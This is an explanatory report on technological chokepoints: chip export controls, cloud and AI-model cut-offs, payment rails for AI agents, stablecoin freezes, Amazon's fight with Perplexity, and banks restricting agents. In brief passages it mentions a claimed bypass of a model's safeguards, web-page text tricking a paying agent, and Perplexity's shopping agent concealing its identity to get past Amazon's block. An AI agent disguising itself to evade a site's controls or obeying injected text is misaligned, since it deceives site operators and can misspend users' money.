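Nobody can observe what China would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips, so supporters of the controls can argue that the gap would have closed without them. Critics can argue that Chinese companies have come within months of the lead anyway. The controls have probably made development slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, especially for the largest training runs, but have not kept them from building strong models.

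### China's reply

China responded with a chokepoint of its own. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Manufacturers keep small stocks of magnets, so the shortage came quickly. Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week in May. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision to allow H20 sales again was part of the deal over magnets.

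In October 2025 China extended its export licensing to five more rare earths and to some foreign goods containing only traces of Chinese material. The rule on foreign goods resembled BIS's claim of authority over chips made in Taiwan. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed that, for a year, China would suspend its October rules and the United States would suspend its new rule extending the export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

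Beijing also began to reject American chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to make chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off switches. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told the largest Chinese technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them.

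When the US offered China the much better H200, China limited imports. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that the US was approving more buyers but deliveries remained negligible. In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowance for each company was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

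Reuters reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them to China but gave no reason. Beijing was denying Chinese companies chips they wanted in order to protect Huawei's market and avoid depending on American approval. A threat to withhold the H200 therefore has little force while Beijing is already keeping it out.

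### Chips that report where they are

The usual proposal for detecting smuggled chips is a ping. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance, t the time between question and answer, and c the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in a Malaysian data centre near Singapore, and a server in Singapore receives the chip's answer 5 milliseconds after sending a question. The chip is then within 750 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

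A slow answer does not prove that a chip has moved, since networks are often slow. A smuggler can also keep the chip off the internet, so that the server gets no answer at all. This does not show where the chip is, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit the buyer, possibly within days of the theft.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check on exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to impose a mechanism, and the department could choose pings, on-site audits or other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a buyer with something to hide could prepare for them.

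In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had already built optional location software. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not comment, and Foster said it had put nothing in writing.

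Congressional negotiators are deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed a group of chip bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The bill requires only a way to verify where a chip is, so it would give the United States the panopticon effect over chips it has already exported, but no chokepoint. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would keep working, although the United States could prosecute the smuggler and block further sales to the buyer. A remote off switch would be a much stronger lever, but Beijing's reaction to location tracking alone suggests that it would also give other countries a much stronger reason to avoid American chips.

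### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also legally get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia and using them over the internet, because BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export.

On November 19, 2026, BIS closed much of this route with a rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other places under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on the government's performance measure. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a leading AI company uses to train a model. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil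 or Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

BIS attached the condition to the chips, over which it has much clearer authority, rather than banning the renting itself. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works only on operators that want more American chips, as nearly all currently do.

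### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs India's second-largest private refinery, in Gujarat. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams.

No Indian or American law required Microsoft to cut off Nayara's services. EU sanctions bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries, but Nayara is an Indian company working in India. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite holding paid licences. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, about eight days after cutting them off, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful.

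Nayara's refinery kept running, though it cut output that summer, mostly because tanker owners and foreign buyers avoided it after the EU's decision. Microsoft's suspension was over-compliance, which the company reversed once it was sued. Nayara got a quicker result than DataCell did in Iceland, partly because an Indian court had power over Microsoft's Indian business, which Microsoft did not want to endanger.

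### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Two months later, Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli government. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and its employees had been protesting for months against its work for the Israeli military.

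Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. Fifty days after the report, on September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said that the company had not read the ministry's files and had relied on its own business records, such as those showing how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands.

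Disabling the account was quick, but the investigation gave the customer weeks of warning. According to *The Guardian*, Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to take it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its part in the surveillance but probably did little to interrupt it. Its other work for the Israeli military, including protection against hackers, continued.

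A cloud provider must either investigate before cutting off a customer, which gives the target time to leave, or act on a name alone, which makes mistakes likely. The International Criminal Court prosecutor's sudden loss of his email had already alarmed Europeans about the risk of such mistakes. In April 2025, before the loss became public, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had promised European customers that the company would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

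### AI models closed by country and by owner

Companies that sell access to AI models choose which countries to serve. OpenAI began blocking connections from China and other unsupported places on July 9, 2024, about two weeks after warning developers. Chinese rivals immediately offered the affected developers discounts and help switching.

Blocking access by location does not stop a Chinese company from getting access through an office in Singapore, so in September 2025 Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported countries. Neither measure stops customers who lie about their location or ownership. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models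 to train their own.

The companies made these decisions themselves, but in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12 the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreigner could use them, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that evening it disabled both models for every customer in the world. Its older models stayed available.

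According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

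The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated answering a foreigner's question over the internet as an export, which contradicted three earlier BIS opinions. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

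On June 26 the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Customers got their access back without a ruling on the lawsuit's main question. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that for users abroad, even in allied countries, access to the best models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days. They recommend keeping open-weight models in reserve, since a provider can't cut off access to a downloaded copy.

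### The Pentagon and Anthropic

When the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. In that dispute, by contrast, Anthropic had refused to allow certain uses and the government tried to make it allow them.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract allowed a wide range of national security work but prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this sequence of events from the later court opinion.

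Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant and a model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. As far as Anthropic knew, neither exception had held up a military mission. Amodei called it contradictory for the Pentagon to threaten both to label the company a security risk and to force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law.

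The Pentagon answered that the military obeys the law and that officials, not a contractor, decide how to use what it buys. Government lawyers also told a court in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. An Anthropic executive replied in a sworn statement that the company could not do this, because it had no access to the copies of Claude running on the military's classified networks and had built no remote off switch into them.

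If that is right, those copies are more like a delivered chip than a cloud account. Anthropic could still have refused to supply newer versions, which a military that plans around a model will want.

The Pentagon's countermeasure extended beyond its own contract with Anthropic. On February 27 Hegseth declared that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, a threat that worked like secondary sanctions. The formal decision of March 3 was narrower. It found that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Contractors had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work but could keep using it for other customers. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI had announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

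Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the law.

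The rulings leave the restriction on Pentagon work in force under the second law. Neither court had to decide whether AI should choose targets or watch Americans. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

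## Payment systems built for AI agents, and who can block them

An AI agent that buys things needs a model, computers to run it, and a way to pay. Since spring 2025, payment and technology companies have built two kinds of payment system for agents. In one, the card networks give the agent a limited substitute for its user's card. In the other, a website quotes a price and the agent's software pays it in stablecoins on a blockchain.

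### Paying with a card token

Mastercard and Visa announced their schemes, Agent Pay and Intelligent Commerce, within a day of each other in April 2025. Both use a token, a substitute card number that works only under set conditions. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay already use card tokens, which are unrelated to crypto tokens.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for no more than $60.

1. The user adds a card to the agent, and the bank that issued the card confirms that the user is the cardholder, for example with a fingerprint check.
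2. The card network creates a token that only this agent can use, and records the user's limits: $60, one purchase, this week.
3. The agent chooses a $45 kettle and gives the shop the token and a one-time code.
4. Both travel to the network by the usual card route.
5. The network checks the token, the code and the limits. It then looks up the real card number and asks the issuing bank to approve the purchase, telling it that an agent is involved.
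6. The issuing bank approves or declines, and the money moves as in any card purchase.

If the agent tried to spend $75, the network could decline the payment at step 5. The user can cancel the token without replacing the card, and can dispute the charge if the kettle never arrives.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a protocol in September 2025 for purchases inside a chatbot. When a user buys something in ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment processor and gets back a token that works only at that shop, up to a maximum amount and for a short time. The shop charges the token through that processor and can reject the order.

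Google's protocol, AP2, provides proof that a user gave an agent permission to make a purchase. The user signs a digital statement of what the agent may buy, and the bank can later compare the purchase with it. AP2 does not move money itself, and Google designed it to work with cards, bank transfers and stablecoins.

### Paying with x402

Web servers answer requests with numbered codes, such as 404 for a missing page. In 1997 the web's designers reserved 402, "Payment Required", for a payment system that did not yet exist, as FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) recounts. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, used the code in a protocol called x402, which it developed with Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and unwanted bots. The Linux Foundation now looks after the protocol.

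Suppose an agent researching coffee prices wants a table of data that costs 5 cents.

1. The agent requests the table.
2. The website answers with code 402, the price, the stablecoin and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet, a program that holds the secret key to its money, signs a permission to move 5 cents of USDC, the dollar stablecoin of the American company Circle.
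4. The agent repeats its request with the signed permission attached.
5. The website passes the permission to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and often covers the network's fee.
6. The website sends the table.

Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* describes a variant in which the agent makes the payment itself and then sends proof. Either way, the buyer needs no account with the seller, and no person has to approve the purchase.

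The user's spending limit has to be built into the wallet or the stablecoin's own program. The simplest limit is to put only $20 in the agent's wallet. A more elaborate wallet can refuse any payment over $1, or any payment once the agent has spent $5 that day. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of these systems, that an agent can misuse money while staying within its limits, for instance if text on a web page tricks it. They also note that payment and delivery happen separately. An agent that pays by x402 and receives nothing has no bank to ask for its money back.

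Card companies have begun working on both designs. Stripe and Tempo, a payments blockchain, launched the Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026 with contributions from Visa. An agent using it can authorise a total at the start of a session and then spend it in tiny amounts, without a separate blockchain transaction each time. The data company Dune sells database queries to agents this way at 5 cents a credit. Visa also wrote a card version of the protocol.

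### Why a card cannot carry a 5-cent payment

Stripe's standard US price for an online card payment is 30 cents plus 2.9% of the amount. On the $45 kettle, that comes to about $1.61, or 3.6%. The fixed 30 cents makes small payments impractical.

The usual estimate earlier in 2026 was that x402 had handled about 150 million payments worth some $50 million in nine months, an average of 33 cents. A card fee of 30 cents plus 2.9% would have taken 31 cents of the average payment, leaving the seller with two cents.

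Cards look worse in more recent counts. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, published by the analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains by September. The table compares this with counts from FintecDaily, which includes data from Chainalysis; OpenZeppelin (2026), which cites the crypto firm Keyrock; and Visa, which excludes some of the activity from its figure.

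| Source | Payments (million) | Value ($ million) | Average payment | Card fee as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin | 176 | 73 | 41 cents | 75% |
| FintecDaily | 165 | 50 | 30 cents | 102% |
| Hodge | 198.9 | 52.7 | 26 cents | 116% |
| Visa | 109.6 | 15.0 | 14 cents | 222% |

The card fee is larger than the payment for any payment below about 31 cents. A transfer of USDC on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments, costs less than a cent.

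Payment sizes vary widely. According to FintecDaily, 87% of x402 payments were for 10 cents or less, but payments above $1 made up 95% of the value on Base, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026). Most x402 payments are therefore far too small for a card, while most of the money moves in payments that a card could handle for a fee. The card fee on a $5 payment would be about 45 cents, or 9%.

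Sellers of cheap digital goods can also use an older solution, selling credit in advance. When an agent's owner buys $20 of credit by card, the seller pays 88 cents in fees. If the agent spends the credit on 400 tables at 5 cents each, the fee comes to about a fifth of a cent per table, as cheap as a blockchain payment. But the owner needs an account with each seller, so stablecoins save the most when an agent buys tiny things from many sellers and rarely returns to any of them. How common that will be is still unclear.

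Payment counts may exaggerate how much agents buy. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interested party can manufacture x402 payments cheaply, so the number of payments does not measure adoption. Someone who controls both the buying and the selling address gets the money back each time and loses only the network fee. At under a cent per payment, a million payments would cost less than $10,000. Hodge concluded that most x402 volume does not come from agents and that much of it is not commerce. A craze for joke crypto tokens also inflated the counts in late 2025.

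Even at face value, the whole $52.7 million equals less than three minutes of Americans' spending on Visa and Mastercard cards, which averaged about $19 million a minute in 2025.

### Who can refuse an agent

| Design | Who can refuse | How | What the agent's user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | AI company behind the agent | Closes the account or stops the agent using certain shops | Use another agent |
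| Both | Shop or website | Blocks automated visitors or rejects the order | Buy elsewhere |
| Card token | Processor or shop's bank | Drops the shop or declines the payment | Find a shop with another processor |
| Card token | Visa or Mastercard | Withholds or cancels the token | Try the other network |
| Card token | Bank that issued the card | Declines payments by agents, as some American banks began to do in 2026 | Change banks |
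| x402 | Exchange that sells stablecoins | Refuses the customer | Use another exchange |
| x402 | Wallet company | Closes the wallet, if it holds the key | Keep the key oneself |
| x402 | Facilitator | Refuses to submit the payment | Use a seller with another facilitator |
| x402 | Operator of the blockchain | Delays or leaves out the payment | Use another blockchain |
| x402 | Stablecoin issuer | Freezes the address | Use another token, if the seller takes it |

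In the card design, Mastercard requires agents to register before they can use its tokens, and Visa gives approved agents a digital signature that shops can check, using a system it built with Cloudflare. A network can therefore shut an agent out of every shop before the agent has tried to buy anything. This power is new, because the networks previously had no dealings with the software a customer used to shop.

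Coinbase appears in several rows of the table. It created the x402 protocol, runs a facilitator that screens addresses for sanctions, is the sole operator of Base, and sells USDC to customers whose identity it has to check. It also earns a share of the interest on the reserves behind USDC. Chainalysis counted 138 million agent payments on Base, about 84% of the 165 million on all chains (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*).

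A user could work around Coinbase at each point. Anyone can run a facilitator, and x402 works on Solana and other blockchains. If Base leaves out a transaction, the user can submit it through Ethereum, the larger blockchain Base is built on, with a delay of up to about half a day. Replacing Circle is harder, because agents have made 98.6% of their blockchain payments in USDC, by Keyrock's count. LeoDex's *AI agents settle $73M on crypto rails, Keyrock report shows* calls that share a concentration risk.

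### How Circle and Tether freeze tokens

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. The program for USDC also keeps a blacklist and rejects any transfer to or from an address on it. Circle can add an address in a single transaction, which freezes the tokens held there.

Tether, the largest issuer, can similarly freeze holdings of its own dollar token, USDT. It can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to a victim or a police force. On the blockchains where most USDT circulates, several of Tether's managers have to approve a freeze, and their request is public before it takes effect. The analytics firm AMLBot reported in 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million out of addresses during this delay since 2017.

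AMLBot counted $3.29 billion that Tether froze at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, and $109 million that Circle froze at 372 addresses. At the start of 2026, USDT made up about 60% of the value of all stablecoins and USDC about a quarter, so the difference in size explains only a small part of the thirtyfold gap. In February 2026, Tether put the total it had frozen since it began at about $4.2 billion.

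The companies' policies explain more of the difference. Tether freezes tokens at the request of police forces around the world, often without a court order, and since December 2023 it has voluntarily frozen addresses on the US sanctions list. Circle generally waits for a legal order or a sanctions listing. Criminals also prefer USDT, which gives Tether more to freeze.

How an owner can recover frozen money depends on who asked for the freeze. In May 2025 Circle froze about $58 million after a New York court order, in a lawsuit over a crypto token that Argentina's president had promoted. The judge heard both sides and released the money in August. Riverstone, a Texas company, had a harder task when it sued Tether in April 2025 over $44.7 million, because Tether had frozen the money after a request from Bulgarian police and there was no American order to appeal.

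The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, will require issuers of dollar stablecoins in the United States to be able to block, freeze and destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to. It is due to take effect by January 18, 2027.

### Tornado Cash and sanctions on software

The US government has also tried to sanction a program with no issuer, the Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash, which hides where crypto came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keeps a secret code. The user later withdraws the same amount to a new address by proving they hold a valid code, without revealing which one. Observers can see the deposits and withdrawals but cannot easily match them.

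In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the crypto mixer Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million for North Korean hackers. Circle promptly froze about $75,000 of USDC in Tornado Cash addresses, and GitHub removed the mixer's code. Chainalysis found that the money flowing into the mixer fell by 68% over the next 30 days. But the program kept running because in 2020 its developers had given up the ability to change it or turn it off.

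Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury with Coinbase's support, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them. The Treasury had relied on a 1977 emergency powers law that lets a president block foreigners' "property", which Trump has since used against the International Criminal Court. The judges held that a program is not property if nobody can alter it, sell it or keep others from using it, because nobody can own it. They left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and a month later a Texas judge barred it from reimposing those sanctions.

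The ruling binds federal courts in only three states and covers only programs that nobody controls. It does not protect an agent that pays in USDC, because Circle controls USDC's program and can change it. Developers of programs that nobody controls can also still be prosecuted. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of Tornado Cash's developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transfer business, though it could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

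### Do blockchains remove gatekeepers?

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that blockchains let agents take part in the economy independently. Banks require a passport or company registration, which software cannot have, but any person or program that can generate a pair of cryptographic keys can open a blockchain address. Xu calls this "permissionless participation". Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues more cautiously that blockchains already let software hold and move money, while ordinary finance would have to put an agent through identity checks and decide who is liable for it. Gong does not conclude that blockchains are safer, and thinks the useful goal is to let agents do more within firm limits.

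Nobody has to approve a new blockchain address, so an agent could open a thousand of them in a second. But an address needs money before it can buy anything, and nearly all the money agents spend is a token that one company can freeze. TFTC, a Bitcoin news outlet, makes this objection to x402, noting that the protocol settles in USDC on a chain that Coinbase controls.

A careful agent could limit how much it loses to a freeze. Ether has no issuer that can freeze it, so an agent could keep its savings in ether and change a few cents into USDC just before each purchase. Circle would then have only seconds to freeze a trivial sum. Sellers are easier targets because they have to publish an address and tend to let money build up there. To pay rent or wages, they also need to convert their USDC into ordinary money, usually through an exchange that knows who they are. Sellers could accept ether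 instead, but its price moves too much for most of them.

Blockchains have also made surveillance easier in one respect. The US Treasury needed a subpoena to see SWIFT's records, but anyone can read the records of Base or Ethereum. TRM and Chainalysis use these records to count agents' payments. The records contain addresses rather than names, but an exchange can often supply the name of an address's owner.

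The x402 design removes some gatekeepers. Card networks cannot block payments, and neither can the user's bank once the user has bought stablecoins. The seller can replace its facilitator or blockchain in a way that it cannot replace Visa. The remaining chokepoint is Circle, whose freezes have so far been rare and mostly based on legal orders.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Shops can block agents under either payment design. Amazon, which takes roughly 40% of American online spending, has gone furthest in blocking them. Its main opponent has been Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user.

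Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for an item, its assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The assistant shops through the user's Amazon account at the user's request, but without Amazon's authorisation.

Browsers send websites a short label, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to label Comet's assistant as an agent, because doing so would have let Amazon block it. PPC Land reports that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Amazon's complaint alleges Perplexity released a version that bypassed it within 24 hours. Amazon also suspended some customers' accounts, then reversed the suspensions, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. In October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of having "persistently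 refused to operate transparently" (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and in November Amazon sued.

Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity in March to stop while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on August 4.

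In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that Perplexity's assistant cannot itself break the federal law against intentionally accessing a computer without permission, because the law punishes "whoever" does so and the assistant is a tool, not a person. The court also found that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, since its servers never contact Amazon's directly. That leaves the user, who is entering their own account. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime for using the assistant.

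Amazon had relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges replied that the 2016 court had assumed, without examining the question, that Power entered Facebook's computers.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which they considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

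The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or whether a company with more control over its agent would count as entering the shop's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, stresses that Comet runs on the shopper's machine. An agent that visits the shop from its maker's servers might not get the same protection.

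On September 10 the appeals court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court based on contract law. It accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon proves that, the factual basis of the August ruling would weaken.

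Amazon had meanwhile begun to block Meta's agent, Muse, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the terms they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

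The comparison is partly fair, since a shop has to deal with the returns and complaints when an agent orders the wrong thing. But Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It launched its own shopping agents in 2025, and it earned $56 billion in 2024 from advertising, much of it from brands that pay for a place in search results. An agent that compares prices has no reason to favour a sponsored product.

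Other shops are deciding which agents to allow. eBay changed its terms in February 2026 to forbid agents that buy without its permission, while Etsy agreed to let people make purchases inside ChatGPT.

The appeals court noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service, which bind customers because they agreed to them when they opened their accounts. The surest penalty for breaking the terms is closing the customer's account, but Amazon then loses the customer, and in 2025 it backed away from closing accounts.

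## US banks' restrictions on AI agents in 2026

In October and November 2026, the largest American banks began keeping AI agents away from their customers' money. No law or regulator required this, and the banks relied on their contracts with customers. A shopper can send an agent blocked by Amazon to another shop, but the agent can't buy anything there without access to the shopper's money.

The restrictions followed the September launch of Muse, Meta's personal agent, which can view a user's bank balances and pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo lost more than 3% within days as Muse overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in the United States. Investors worried that the agent would find customers cheaper providers.

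### Who blocked what

The dates below come from *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), Axios, and PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Bank | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 13 | JPMorgan | Says it will keep outside agents out of customers' accounts |
| October 14 | Bank of America | Says a person should approve money before it leaves an account |
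| By October 19 | Citi | Says outside agents may not log in or make transactions |
| By October 22 | Morgan Stanley | Starts blocking outside agents, according to people familiar with the decision |
| October 27 | JPMorgan | Changes its terms so that customers bear losses from agents they let in |
| October 27 | Bank of America | Warns customers not to give agents their logins |
| November 13 | JPMorgan | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that it blocks agents using customers' card numbers |
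| Week of November 16 | Citi | Makes customers bear the harm even if hackers break into the AI tool |
| November 24 | Wells Fargo | Starts treating an agent's requests as the customer's own |

PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens sent its customers a similar message. Charles Schwab, a broker that holds $13.3 trillion for its clients, said on October 14 that it was blocking agents that tried to log in as clients, according to the Chinese newswire 财联社 in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026).

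Wells Fargo was less strict than the other banks. In its notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (Wells Fargo, 2026), the bank assumes that some of them will use outside agents. It leaves them responsible for managing the agents' access and reserves the right to block particular tools.

### Looking without touching

Most of these banks still let an agent see an account. Suppose a customer wants Muse to help her save.

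1. Muse opens a window from Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts.
2. She chooses her bank and logs in on the bank's own page, so Muse never sees her password.
3. She picks the accounts she wants to share.
4. The bank gives Plaid a digital key that fetches balances and transactions and can do nothing else.
5. Muse notices $8,000 in an account that pays almost no interest and suggests moving $5,000.
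6. She logs in to the bank and moves the money herself.

This is read-only access, which budgeting programs such as Quicken have used for years. She can cancel the key at any time without changing her password. If she had given Muse the password instead, it could have done anything she can do online, including sending the $8,000 to a stranger. She would have had to change the password to be sure of stopping it.

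Some firms are trying limited access for AI agents. Schwab plans a controlled connection that would let outside models read balances and investment research but not transfer money. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that the German bank Scalable Capital went further in August. Its customers can have ChatGPT, Claude or Grok set up savings plans and place trades, but the customer must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

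### Card numbers and the Stripe route

A customer can bypass the card networks' token schemes, under which the bank learns that an agent is paying, by typing her card number into an agent. The agent fills in the shop's checkout page as she would, and her bank receives an ordinary request to approve a purchase. JPMorgan now blocks such purchases when it detects them. In November, agents were still using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi, so a JPMorgan customer who also had one of those cards could use it to get round the block.

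Agents can also pay with a one-time virtual card from Stripe, a card number that exists only in software and works for a single purchase. The shop charges the virtual card, so the approval request goes to the bank that issued it, not to JPMorgan. If Stripe then collects the money from the customer's Chase card, JPMorgan would see a charge from Stripe. To block it, JPMorgan might also have to refuse Stripe charges that no agent made.

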